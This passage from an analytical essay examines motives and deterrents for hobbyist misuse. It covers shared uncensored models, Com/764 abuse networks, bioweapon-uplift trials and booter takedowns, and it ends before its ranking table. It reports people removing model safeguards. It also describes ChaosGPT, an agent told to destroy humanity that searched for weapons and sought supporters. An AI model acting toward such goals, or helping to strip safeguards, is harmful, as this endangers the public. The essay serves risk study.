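An archive that specialises in models removed from other sites supplied nearly all the adapted sexual models that 4chan members shared. Of the models shared through it, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once and were still available. Potential victims mostly benefited when hackers outgrew their hobby, but when a hobbyist loses interest in making models, this only prevents new ones, and the existing ones remain available.

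Members of r/LocalLLaMA tended not to worry about the misuse of open-weight models, arguing that there will always be bad actors whether or not models are available. That is true, but availability affects how many of them can do what they want.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these differences could matter more than motive:

Expected harm = people who try × share who succeed × share of those who turn it on others × average harm per case

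Suppose 10,000 people try to remove a model's safeguards, 10% of them succeed, and 1% of those who succeed use the modified model to hurt somebody. That makes 10 cases. If each causes $5,000 in damage, the total is $50,000.

Then someone releases an easier tool. Now 50,000 people try and 60% succeed, so 30,000 people have a working model. Their motives are no worse than before, and 1% of them still hurt somebody. All the numbers below are invented:

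| Scenario | People who try | Share who succeed | Share who turn it on others | Cases | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult tool | 10,000 | 10% | 1% | 10 | $50,000 |
| Easy tool, same motives | 50,000 | 60% | 1% | 300 | $1,500,000 |
| Easy tool, newcomers more harmless | 50,000 | 60% | 0.5% | 150 | $750,000 |
| One maker's shared copy | 20,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 90 | $450,000 |

With the easy tool, harm rises thirtyfold although nobody has become more malicious. The newcomers might well be less likely to be malicious than the original enthusiasts, but even if the malicious share fell by half, harm would still be 15 times its original level. To cancel out the tool's effect, the share would have to fall from one in 100 to one in 3,000.

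In the last row, a single maker who never hurts anyone publishes one model. If 20,000 people download it, 90% get it running and one in 200 of those misuses it, there are 90 cases of misuse. Even a careful study of the maker's motives would have led us to expect none.

It would be fair to blame the maker only for misuse that wouldn't have happened without its model. If nine in ten of the 90 people who misused it would have done the same with another model, the maker added only nine cases, or $45,000 of harm. One more model probably makes little difference when thousands of similar ones are already available, but the first uncensored version of a much more capable model could add a lot of harm, because people would have no equivalent to use instead.

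The calculation is too simple in several ways, though none of them makes motive look like a better guide to total harm. The terms aren't independent, since a person with a serious grudge may try harder and be more likely to succeed. An easier tool could also attract people more malicious than the enthusiasts, who were willing to learn the skill for its own sake. And one rare case could do more damage than all the others together, which an average harm per case doesn't show.

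### What motive can predict

Of the five things a motive might predict, it best predicts whom people hurt. Thieves went after organisations with money or valuable records, and people seeking sexual images targeted women. Hackers who were merely curious mostly hurt nobody, or hurt whoever was in the way.

Motive should also help predict what stops people. For example, a hacking competition wouldn't satisfy someone who wants an erotic story. This is a reasonable inference from the interviews, but it needs testing against the results of past attempts to stop hackers.

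Motive is only moderately useful for predicting how long people persist. Curiosity should fade sooner than a wish for money or sexual content. But people who made their first model with an easy-to-use tool were more likely to publish a second, so the effort needed to make another may matter as much as the original motive.

How many people try something forbidden depends more on access than on curiosity. People were presumably just as curious about forbidden things in 1990 as they are now, but trying has become much easier, and far more people have tried to get past a chatbot's refusal than ever wrote viruses.

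Motive is least useful for predicting how much damage people do, because that also depends on what the model can do, how many people have a copy and how well the victims can defend themselves. A curious teenager who gets a stronger model next year will have the same motive but could do much more damage by mistake.

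## Would anyone cause mass harm for fun?

A curious teenager could do serious damage by mistake, but a more frightening possibility is that somebody would kill thousands of people on purpose, for amusement or admiration. One reassuring argument is that people who act for fun would never do this. It has three premises:

1. They want an audience, and mass killing would horrify any audience they care about.
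2. They want to stay alive and out of prison, if only to enjoy the result.
3. They have moral limits, like the virus writers who disapproved of destructive code.

These premises probably describe most hobbyists fairly well, but the conclusion has to hold for nearly everyone, because a single exception could cause a catastrophe.

### Groups that admire cruelty

Whether an audience restrains people depends on what it admires. The Com, short for "the Community", is a loose international network of online groups. In July 2025 the FBI estimated that it had thousands of current or recent members, typically aged 11 to 25. Their crimes range from stealing cryptocurrency to sexually extorting children, and the FBI lists notoriety among their motives, along with money, retaliation, ideology and sexual gratification.

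Europol (2026), the European Union's police agency, reports that members earn that notoriety through the material they produce or extort from victims, with more extreme material bringing higher status. They often livestream the abuse while others cheer. Some force victims to cut the abuser's online name into their own skin, then share the pictures to build a reputation.

The EU's counter-terrorism coordinator told Fortune (2026) that this was "violence for the sake of violence", though that isn't quite right if the violence wins status, one of the oldest motives in hacking. Fun also poorly describes some members' motives, since Europol reports that minors are both victims and perpetrators, and groups use extortion to control their victims.

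The problem is so large that we can't say people who want recognition generally avoid cruelty. *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (NCITE, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the FBI had more than 350 open investigations connected to 764, a part of the Com notorious for abusing children, and to similar groups. *Europol Operation Targets Online Network Exploiting Minors* (eSecurity Planet) reports that a year-long operation across 28 countries led to 30 arrests.

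Most of this abuse targets one person at a time, though, and willingness to torment one person for status doesn't imply willingness to kill thousands. PERIL's *True Crime and Gore Networks in NVE Incidents* (2026) provides the best evidence on killing. It analyzes 214 incidents of "nihilistic violent extremism" (violence without a single unifying ideology). Of these, 47 had links to the fringe of true-crime fandom, where people treat mass killers as celebrities and draw fan art of them. Another 99 had links only to communities that share gore. Just 21 incidents had links to both, but they accounted for 28% of all deaths. Juveniles were responsible for two thirds of those 21 incidents, compared with a quarter of the incidents with neither link.

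PERIL counted incidents, so we can't tell how many people spend time in these communities and never hurt anyone. Some of the killers may also have joined because they already wanted to kill. The fan art still weakens the premise about survival, because a killer can hope for admirers after his death.

Most members of the Com seem to care about staying free. They hide their identities, and the FBI reports that some recruit American juveniles because they mistakenly believe the justice system can't pursue minors. The penalties can be severe. In August 2026, a member of 764 received a record 77-year federal sentence, according to CBS News' *Member of online extremist network "764" gets record 77 years in prison* (2026). So the survival premise may hold for most of these people, and wanting to stay free may restrain them even though their morals and their audience don't.

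Not everyone agrees that these groups belong with terrorists. Malkki's *Is “nihilistic violent extremism” actually violent extremism?* questions the extremism label. If much of what they do is abuse for status or sexual gratification, calling it extremism could make members seem more interested in mass killing than they are.

### Hoaxes and a stunt

Swatting means making a fake emergency call so that police rush to a victim's home. According to the FBI, people often enter the Com through swatting, and members also use it to distract attention from cryptocurrency thefts.

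Hoaxes offer some support for the reassuring argument. A fake bomb threat causes some of the panic of a real bomb, so someone who only wants panic has little reason to build a real one. But hoaxes like swatting can still get people hurt, and the FBI says some swatters go on to worse crimes, though it doesn't say how many. In Britain, most of the young people involved in booter-style attacks didn't go on to more serious computer crime.

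The best-known attempt to destroy humanity with AI was also a kind of hoax. In April 2023 an anonymous YouTuber asked whether ChatGPT could destroy humanity, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023). The YouTuber modified Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal step by step, and called the result ChaosGPT. Its goals included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. The program displayed a warning that running it continuously was "potentially dangerous", but the YouTuber did so anyway.

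ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons available. Futurism reported that it also tried to find supporters on Twitter, without success. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* called it macabre or entertaining, depending on your point of view. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* treated it as an example of the risk from individual bad actors and noted that it was one of the first uses anybody found for Auto-GPT.

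ChaosGPT is poor evidence that the YouTuber wanted anyone to die. The YouTuber posted a 25-minute video of its progress, which people planning a massacre don't usually do, and surely expected the program to fail. But the joke was safe only because the model was weak, and someone could give the same instruction to a much more capable agent. Most people would presumably stop giving such instructions once an agent could carry them out, but only if they noticed that it could. ChaosGPT also ran on a hosted model, GPT-3.5, so OpenAI could have cut it off, but nobody could have done that if it had used an open-weight model on the YouTuber's own computer.

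### How few people would be enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery. He thinks people would have destroyed many cities. He argues that in any large population, a few people will choose almost any given action, however immoral or self-defeating. He calls those who would help destroy civilization, even if they would suffer greatly for it, "the apocalyptic residual".

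If each of N people with the means to cause mass harm has a probability p of using them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 0.1% with 1,000 people, 63% with a million, and over 99.99% with ten million. This assumes that people decide independently, but Bostrom expects the first attack to make others more likely, because everyone would then know that it was possible.

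The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to build and still threaten civilization. Bostrom imagines a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and thinks civilization might survive that. If the same effort could produce a disease capable of killing billions, he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

His list of motives includes ideological hatred, revenge, extortion and delusion, as well as wanting "to see what would happen". So his argument would still apply to people with the other motives, even if the reassuring argument were right about everyone who acts for fun.

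In a note, Bostrom compares these people to malicious hackers, whose motives also include extortion and curiosity. But he says the number willing to use nuclear weapons is surely much smaller than the number willing to hack. Many people who would crash a stranger's computer would never consider killing the stranger, so the share of hackers who do damage is not a usable estimate of p.

The usual reply is that p isn't zero, but very few people will have the means. An attacker needs intent, skill, materials and the persistence to finish, and one person rarely has all four. Tucker's *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* reports sceptics' view that building a virus takes several kinds of expertise, including tacit knowledge, the know-how that people mostly acquire by doing the work.

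Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100 meets each of the four requirements and that the requirements are unrelated. Then one person in 100 million meets all four, or about 80 people worldwide. But the requirements are related, because someone with a strong enough intent may acquire the skill or recruit people who have it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

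The reply is more convincing about people who want fun. Months of dull, dangerous work offer little to a curious or bored person, and there are much easier ways to impress friends. Sadists may be an exception, since in one experiment they were the people who put up with a tedious task for the chance to hurt somebody.

### What became of the biohackers

People have worried before that hobbyists might cause mass harm. In the 2000s, enthusiasts began doing genetic engineering outside universities and companies, and newspapers called them "biohackers". Tucker and Zilinskas (2006), in *The Promise and Perils of Synthetic Biology*, described scientists building living machines with many of the strategies that engineers use to make computer chips. The worry was that if biology was becoming like computing, it might get its own virus writers, whose viruses would make people ill.

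In 2008 a US congressional commission predicted a bioterrorist attack on the United States by 2013, though not specifically by hobbyists. The Atlantic imagined anonymous biohackers in 2016 designing a virus to kill the president.

*Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) surveyed 359 of these hobbyists and found them much less frightening. In the previous two years, 45% had added a gene to bacteria and only 13% had synthesised a gene. Grushkin and colleagues compared this to a group of computer users in which few had written a program and less than half had installed one. Only 8% of the hobbyists worked exclusively at home. The rest used shared spaces, where other people could see what they were doing, and most directors of American community labs knew their local FBI contacts. Someone quoted in Vice's *For the Most Part, DIY Biologists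 Are Not Working on Creating Pandemics* said the lone biologist in a garage was largely a metaphor borrowed from computer science.

Anyone secretly making a weapon was unlikely to fill in the survey, just as the most malicious virus writers had little reason to answer Gordon. But no hobbyist is known to have started an epidemic since, so the comparison with virus writers led to a bad forecast.

It is not clear why biohackers have a good record. They may have been decent people, or they may have been beginners who worked around other people and lacked dangerous materials. If the second explanation matters more, the good record depends on conditions that could change. Someone who asks an open-weight model for advice at home has no lab-mates to notice, though they would still need a laboratory to act on the advice.

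### Does AI give novices the missing skill?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory of whether AI models help novices with biology tasks. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal lab experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading hosted models without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

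Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, though both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

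AI helps novices much more on tasks they can do entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that it raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical lab work, and that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

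Comparisons with older trials don't help much. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), two earlier laboratory studies had only eight and ten participants.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that chatbots' inability to teach hands-on skill only partly explained the laboratory result. In one task, 56 people in the AI group had seemed to choose the right materials, but only 29 of them had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41%, not 21%.

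Many of the others had been following bad advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may be a little high, since people who avoided bad advice may also have been better at lab work. Even so, the trial is now only weak evidence that current models don't help.

Newer evidence is still thin. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's new model, Beam, helped novices plan a biological weapon more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results weren't statistically significant. It also only compared the two models with each other. If they helped equally, releasing Beam might add little risk, but both could still be dangerous. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

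### The overconfident experimenter

Everything so far concerns people who want to cause mass harm. Someone could also cause it without wanting to, and the history of hacking is much more informative about that case.

Hobbyist hackers never killed thousands of people, but that is little evidence of whether they would have. Their programs could crash computers and delete files, so hardly any of them had a realistic chance to kill on that scale. They did have many chances to misjudge what a program would do. The clearest example is Morris, whose worm copied itself far faster than he expected.

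Professionals make such mistakes too. Bostrom describes an American nuclear test in 1954 that scientists expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom has a separate category for technologies with a hidden risk so great that even responsible people would devastate civilization by using them. That category doesn't quite cover a hobbyist who releases a worm to see how far it spreads, because responsible people wouldn't release it. The hobbyist isn't part of the apocalyptic residual either, because he doesn't want a disaster.

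The reassuring argument doesn't apply to someone like this. He can want applause, hope for a long life and have good morals, and still get a number wrong. He would need a laboratory and the right materials before a mistake in biology could hurt anyone, but he may already have everything he needs on his own computer to make a harmful mistake with software.

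## Which deterrents worked on people who hacked for fun?

Some deterrents worked on hobbyist hackers, usually for a few weeks or months. Police and companies have tried punishing them, closing the services they use, warning them, offering them legal alternatives and making attacks harder. Threats may stop people from releasing a program whose effects they can't predict, though they don't stop people from making mistakes. The evidence is much better for booters than for viruses, because researchers can count booter attacks week by week.

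### Arresting virus writers

In April 1999 American police arrested David L. Smith for releasing the Melissa virus. The security company ICSA predicted that locking up virus writers would at least pause the growth of viruses. To test this, Gordon planned to ask virus writers the same questions before and after Smith's sentencing, but the court kept postponing it, so she had only the first set of answers when she published her results in 2000.

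All 11 people from the virus-writing scene who answered her said the arrest had had no impact on the scene, and none expected any in the long run. Of the 16 antivirus researchers, eight saw an impact, seven didn't, and one wasn't sure.

In longer answers, though, virus writers described several effects. One thought the arrest had "probably stopped a few kids". Another said some authors had become more careful about putting their names on their work. A third said people were now afraid to release anything, and that the scene had lost an important server, whose operator had run it at work and lost his job. So the arrest may have affected how viruses circulated more than whether people wrote them.

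Gordon also plotted how many new viruses appeared in the wild each month and marked the dates of well-known arrests and prosecutions. She saw no obvious drop after any of them. This is a fairly weak test, as she acknowledged, because the monthly numbers fluctuate and a virus can take months to spread. She could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Her third measure was how easily people could find viruses online. In March 2000 she searched Google for "virii", a plural popular with virus writers, and found live viruses or their source code on 65 of the first 1,000 results. In August she found them on 102 of the first 360. Checking fewer results would tend to raise the share, since the top results are usually the most relevant. But even if all 65 of the March sites had been among the first 360, they would have made up 18% of those results, compared with 28% in August. Unless Google had changed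 how it ranked pages, viruses had become easier to find.

She also asked people at DEFCON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, how they would react to a law against writing viruses. She approached them early on the first day, while they were still sober. A sizeable group said the law would make them more likely to write a virus, mainly because they thought it would restrict free speech. They risked nothing by saying this to a researcher, so I doubt that many of them would have written one.

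The best explanation for these disappointing results came from an antivirus researcher in Hong Kong. He told Gordon that he often smelled smoke in lifts there, despite a HK$5,000 fine for smoking in them, because nobody ever got caught. Very few virus writers got caught either. The researcher thought a fine of HK$100 would soon end the smoking if half the smokers had to pay it.

### Light sentences and one large reward

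The people who wrote the famous worms mostly avoided prison. Morris got three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000. Jaschan got a suspended sentence. De Guzman wasn't punished, because the Philippines had no law against what he had done. Smith went to prison for 20 months. Christopher Pile, a British virus writer known as the Black Baron, had been sentenced to 18 months in 1995. One virus writer and one antivirus researcher separately told Gordon that nothing changed after Pile's case.

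We can't learn much about deterrence from these cases, because anyone whom Morris's conviction scared out of writing a worm never became famous. Young hackers also got mixed messages. While Smith was facing up to 40 years in prison, a company that had hired another virus author was boasting that it had beaten many rivals to a "rare computer professional".

Microsoft's reward for information seems to have worked better, at least once. People who knew Jaschan told Microsoft about him, the police arrested him within days, and two informants later shared $250,000. A similar reward for the author of Mydoom never led to an arrest. Rewards especially threaten people who hack for status, because they have to tell somebody what they did, and anyone they tell could turn them in. They threaten people much less if they work alone and don't want an audience, or if they are professionals whose associates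 would incriminate themselves by talking.

### How researchers counted booter attacks

Booter customers were mostly gamers who wanted to knock each other offline, so they are a reasonable group for studying what deters hobbyists. In 2019 Collier and colleagues compared the dates of police actions with the number of attacks.

Many booters trick badly configured machines into sending traffic to a victim. The researchers used decoys that looked like such machines but took no part in attacks. Whenever a booter tried to use the decoys, the researchers could record the victim's internet address. They also collected the running totals of attacks that booters publish to attract customers.

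They then estimated how many attacks there would have been each week without any intervention. They had five years of data but modelled only June 2016 to April 2019, when growth was fairly steady. In simplified form, their model was:

log(expected attacks) = starting level + 0.010 × weeks + adjustment for the month + effect of any intervention

The coefficient of 0.010 means that attacks were growing by about 1% a week, or roughly two thirds a year. The coefficient for an FBI operation in December 2018 was −0.393, which means that attacks were about a third lower than the model would have predicted without the operation (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.675).

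The researchers found five periods in which attacks fell significantly below the prediction, then looked for an event that could explain each one:

| Event | Drop below the prediction | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
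| Sentencing in the Mirai case, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI operation, December 2018 | 32% | at least 10 weeks |

Looking for the cause of a drop after finding it can produce false matches. The researchers had about a dozen police actions and court cases to choose from in under three years, so some drops would have happened near one by chance.

### Why did arrests and sentences do so little?

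Two of the five drops followed sentencings, and the one after the Mirai sentencing was the deepest. But Collier and colleagues concluded that court cases had no consistent effect, because other sentencings had no visible effect and something else may have disrupted the market that autumn. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, added that the drops appeared in Poland, France and Russia rather than in the countries where the cases took place. However, the 2019 figures also show a 31% drop in attacks on the United States, where the Mirai sentencing took place.

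The conclusion is probably right, but the researchers seem more willing to look for another cause when a drop follows a sentencing than when it follows a takedown.

Arrests did no better. Of the 45 arrests in the 2021 study, 38 were part of campaigns that had no significant effect on attacks. To find out why, the researchers interviewed nine people who ran booters and searched messages from 236 chat channels. Operators outside the United States and Europe felt out of reach of the police, while customers and small operators thought they were too unimportant to bother with. "Relax boss the FBI aren't interested in anyone in this server," one customer wrote. Nobody in the channels discussed sentencings. Operators assumed that anyone who got caught had made a mistake they themselves would avoid.

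They were mostly right about the risk, as the smokers in Hong Kong were. Harsher sentences would have made little difference to people who didn't expect to be sentenced.

### Closing the shops

Taking a booter offline cuts off its customers whether or not they're afraid. When police took down Webstresser, then the biggest booter, its customers lost their accounts and any money in them. Smaller booters that had been reselling its attacks also went offline. But attacks recovered after three weeks, as customers found other services. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for a while, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

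Closing the HackForums market had a longer effect. An FBI agent phoned the forum's owner, who then banned booter adverts and removed the section that carried them. Nobody shut down the booters themselves, but newcomers had to work harder to find one, and customers lost the place where they compared services and reassured each other. Attacks on Britain fell by 48% and stayed low for 15 weeks. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed too, and later attempts failed, so the community split into many small chat groups.

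The 13 weeks probably overstate the effect of the forum closure a little, because other enforcement happened around the same time. In early December 2016, in the middle of that period, police in 13 countries arrested 34 booter customers and interviewed or cautioned 101 suspects. Police had also arrested the operators of vDOS, a very large booter, that September.

In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domain names, which took seven working services offline, and announced three arrests. Some people who maintained booters' servers quit. One told the researchers that the risk was no longer worth such tedious work. A single surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market.

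The timing makes the effect hard to measure. The FBI acted just before Christmas because attacks usually rise in the holidays. But the model covers only three Christmases, and the researchers attribute a change in attacks during each one to an intervention, so they had no ordinary Christmas for comparison. A holiday lull can't explain a drop that lasted until the end of February, but it might have made the FBI's action look more effective in the first weeks than it was. Booters also seem to have been switching to attacks that the decoys couldn't record, because from March 2019 the booters' own totals kept growing while the decoys' numbers levelled off.

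### Bigger takedowns with shorter effects

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domain names and took about half of all working booters offline. In May 2023 the FBI seized another 13 domain names, mostly from booters that had come back.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of the takedowns using four separate sets of attack records. Attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the December takedown and recovered within about six weeks, but barely changed after the one in May.

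Of the 48 booters that lost a domain in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 that lost one in May came back. The returning booters had far fewer visitors, typically 80% to 90% fewer after December. But attacks recovered, so customers must have gone elsewhere or been replaced by new ones. The two largest booters, which reported over half of all attacks, survived both takedowns.

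Seizing three times as many domains had a shorter effect than the 2018 operation, perhaps partly because booter operators had more practice at recovering. Booters that police seized twice typically needed only about an hour to get a newly bought domain working the second time. Vu and colleagues also suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. Most of the 23 booters that never returned after December shut down quietly, but one operator called the income "risky and unsustainable" and another looked for freelance programming work.

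The true effect could be even smaller, because two of the four sets of records also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. But all four show a drop in 2022, so I think the takedown had some effect.

A six-week drop in attacks is still worthwhile. In one set of records, attacks fell from about 45,000 a week to 25,000. That would be about 120,000 fewer attacks over six weeks if the gap stayed that wide. Some people may only have postponed their attacks, since the numbers later rose above their old level. *Taking Down Booters*, a post by the researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that even brief disruption is useful in school holidays, and that stopping booters from being casual tools for teenagers would be a success.

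The police also tried to make customers distrust the market. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that showed a warning to people who registered. The fake sites got about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest collapsed after roughly a week. Afterwards, people on HackForums talked less about police incompetence and more about their fear of arrest than they had five years earlier. We can't tell whether the fake sites, the takedowns or the arrests caused this change.

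These measures did not eliminate booters. Police seized another 53 of their domains in April 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### Adverts that said it was illegal

The most promising result came from a much cheaper measure, Google adverts warning that booter attacks were illegal. The National Crime Agency bought the adverts from late December 2017 to June 2018, and they appeared when young people in Britain searched for booters. The aim was to reach people when they were first thinking about an attack, before other customers told them it was harmless.

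Attacks on Britain stopped growing while the adverts ran. With attacks on each country indexed to 100 in June 2016, attacks on Britain trended upward by 3.2 points per period in 2017, and attacks on the United States by 5.3. During the campaign, the British trend was almost flat, at −0.1, while the American trend steepened to 6.8. Attacks on Britain began growing again a few months after the campaign ended. The researchers think the adverts mainly stopped new customers from starting, since existing customers already knew where to go and didn't need to search.

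The whole campaign cost a few thousand pounds, so the adverts were very good value if they caused the change. In January 2018, the first full month, Google displayed them only about 12,700 times, and people clicked on them 517 times.

The decoys recorded where the victims were, not the attackers, but this is a minor problem because online games usually match players with others in the same country. A bigger problem is that the National Crime Agency was also visiting young people at home and running workshops for them at the time, so the adverts may explain only part of the effect.

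Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, tested whether the result held elsewhere. (DDoS is the kind of attack that booters sell.) They studied seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, using records from the same network of decoys. For each campaign, they compared the change in attacks in that country with the change in similar countries that had no adverts.

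The results varied widely, from a 36% fall in attacks in Portugal to a 30% rise during one of the two Dutch campaigns. The other five estimates ranged from a 27% fall to a 14% rise, and none was statistically significant. A second analysis of the Portuguese data gave a much less clear result.

Moneva and Leukfeldt conclude that the British finding may not have been entirely robust. That seems fair, but their study was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. In Denmark, for example, even an apparent fall of 27% wasn't statistically significant. The later campaigns also differed from the British one. Some of their adverts appealed to fair play instead of the law, and five of the seven campaigns also covered other kinds of hacking. Google cut the Norwegian campaign short for allegedly breaking its advertising rules.

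### Which warning do people notice?

Moneva and Leukfeldt had also helped the Dutch police compare four adverts. In Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, in *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime*, the researchers report how often people clicked on each when it appeared at the top of the search results:

| Type of message | What the advert told people | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Attacks ruin the game for everyone, including your friends | 9.3% |
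| Legal | Attacks are illegal | 7.6% |
| Informative | Learn how attacks affect games | 7.0% |
| Redirecting | Play fair and improve your gaming skills | 5.4% |

People clicked on the social message most often, which is some evidence that they cared about what their friends thought. This fits research Gordon cited in 2000, which found that parents and friends influence young offenders more than the police do. But the clicks don't show that anyone decided to stop hacking, and about 85% of the people who clicked left the police's web page immediately.

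Clicks may be especially misleading as a measure of the legal message's effect, because anyone who reads "A DDoS attack is illegal" has already had the whole warning. The National Crime Agency officer behind the British adverts similarly said that people didn't need to click as long as they saw that the police were there. The social advert's slightly accusing question may have made readers curious about who was asking.

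Other researchers set up computers for hackers to attack and showed some of those who broke in a warning banner saying, for example, that somebody was monitoring the system. Moneva and colleagues describe the results as mixed. The banners didn't reduce first break-ins, which is unsurprising if intruders saw them only after getting in, and they had little or no effect on whether intruders came back. But in one experiment and a repeat of it, intruders who saw a banner left sooner.

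Even that finding is disputed, because many of the intruders may have been automated programs, which a warning can't deter. Banners worked better in an experiment where some of them halved the number of visits to a barely legal pornography site. Those visitors were more likely to be human, but they were ordinary internet users rather than hackers.

### A visit from the police

A personal warning should be more frightening than an advert, because it proves the police know who you are. In August 2015 British police arrested six customers of a booter called LizardStresser and visited about 50 other people who had registered with it. Registering wasn't a crime, so officers just explained that attacks were illegal and could do serious damage. Police later planned to visit or warn 250 British customers of Webstresser.

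Nobody has isolated the effect of these visits. They usually came alongside arrests, adverts or takedowns, and attack records can't show whether the people who got a visit were the ones who stopped. To find out, police could visit a random half of the customers in a seized database and compare how many in each half reoffended.

The best evidence so far comes from one former booter operator, who told Collier and colleagues that he quit after American police emailed him. He expected such messages to work better than arrests because they scare people and give them a second chance. He may be right, but operators who ignored the same email had less reason to mention it. European police tried the same idea in April 2026, when they emailed 75,000 people to ask them to stop their attacks, according to a TechCrunch headline listed by the security company Aviatrix.

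### Something legal to do instead

People who hack out of curiosity or for recognition might be just as happy with a legal way to do it. Bug bounties are the best-known attempt to provide one. A company lets hobbyists explore a real system and agrees not to sue them if they follow its rules. It promises to pay anyone who reports a security flaw and usually thanks them in public, which helps them build a reputation.

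Bounties help companies find flaws, but it is much harder to show that they prevent crime, because many of the people who report flaws would never have broken the law anyway. Bounties also offer little to someone who wants to beat a rival at a video game this evening.

Police have also set up schemes for young people who are already in trouble. In the Netherlands, Hack_Right tries to steer young hackers towards legal uses of their skills. Britain's Cyber Choices combines adverts, home visits and workshops, some with mentors from security companies. Both are based on the assumption that these teenagers like computers more than crime, which fits what the National Crime Agency learned from interviewing them.

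Such schemes are easy to overrate, because most young offenders stop early with or without one. Going by the National Crime Agency's figures for booter-style attacks, the organisers of a scheme that had no effect could still report that nearly nine in ten participants never went on to more serious computer crime. To show that a scheme works, they would need to compare participants with similar teenagers who didn't take part.

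The Dutch adverts give a small reason to doubt that offering legal alternatives works, because the advert that suggested one got the fewest clicks. But the alternative was improving your gaming skills, which is less exciting than winning by cheating. An advert offering something closer to hacking might have got more clicks.

### Boredom and embarrassment

Many people stopped without police intervention. The former virus writers Gordon studied typically said they had got bored or run out of time. Booter customers also lost interest quickly. Operators told Collier and colleagues they relied on large numbers of people who bought a few attacks and then stopped.

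Running a booter was duller than using one. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues describe how hacking became an industry with shared services that somebody has to maintain, mostly by answering customers and keeping servers running. In *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a summary of the study on Light Blue Touchpaper, they write that people are far more likely to leave because of burnout than because of the courts.

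Booter work also earned little respect, so it was a poor way to impress other hackers. They looked down on booters because using one took no skill, and even customers made fun of each other. "Denial of service is for kids," one wrote in a booter's own chat channel.

This evidence comes mostly from interviews and chat messages, so we don't know what share of people left out of boredom. People may also prefer to say they were bored than that they were scared. Boredom and fear can also combine, as with the server manager who quit after the FBI's operation. He had presumably found the job tedious for some time, but the risk made him unwilling to keep putting up with it.

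Boredom is also less effective at deterring people looking for a thrill. If maintaining a server bores them, they may take up something more difficult. The researchers found that a few people with enough skill and drive responded by learning to find security flaws themselves.

### Making attacks harder

Better security works even if nobody is persuaded to stop hacking. The switch to hard disks, for example, nearly wiped out the Brain virus. A change like that can end a technique for good, which no arrest has done.

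Security changes often take a while to work, though, because people have to adopt them. The Sasser worm appeared more than two weeks after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used, but many organisations still hadn't installed the fix.

Attackers can also switch to other methods or targets. Many websites now pay companies to filter out the traffic that booters send, which makes the simplest attacks much less effective against them. Booters responded partly by offering other kinds of attack, and home connections remained easy targets. The decoys recorded a smaller shift of the same kind, as one way of bouncing traffic off other machines became less common and another replaced it.

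Making attacks inconvenient to buy may be almost as good as making them impossible, at least for casual customers. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, vDOS had to ask its customers for Bitcoin instead. Only 11% of those who had paid through PayPal switched, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the rest might have left anyway, but most evidently either didn't want attacks badly enough to learn a new way to pay or found another booter that was easier to pay. vDOS probably still made a profit.

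### Ranking the deterrents

The table ranks the deterrents by the strength of the evidence that they reduced hacking, strongest first. The ranking is a judgement, and the middle places are close.

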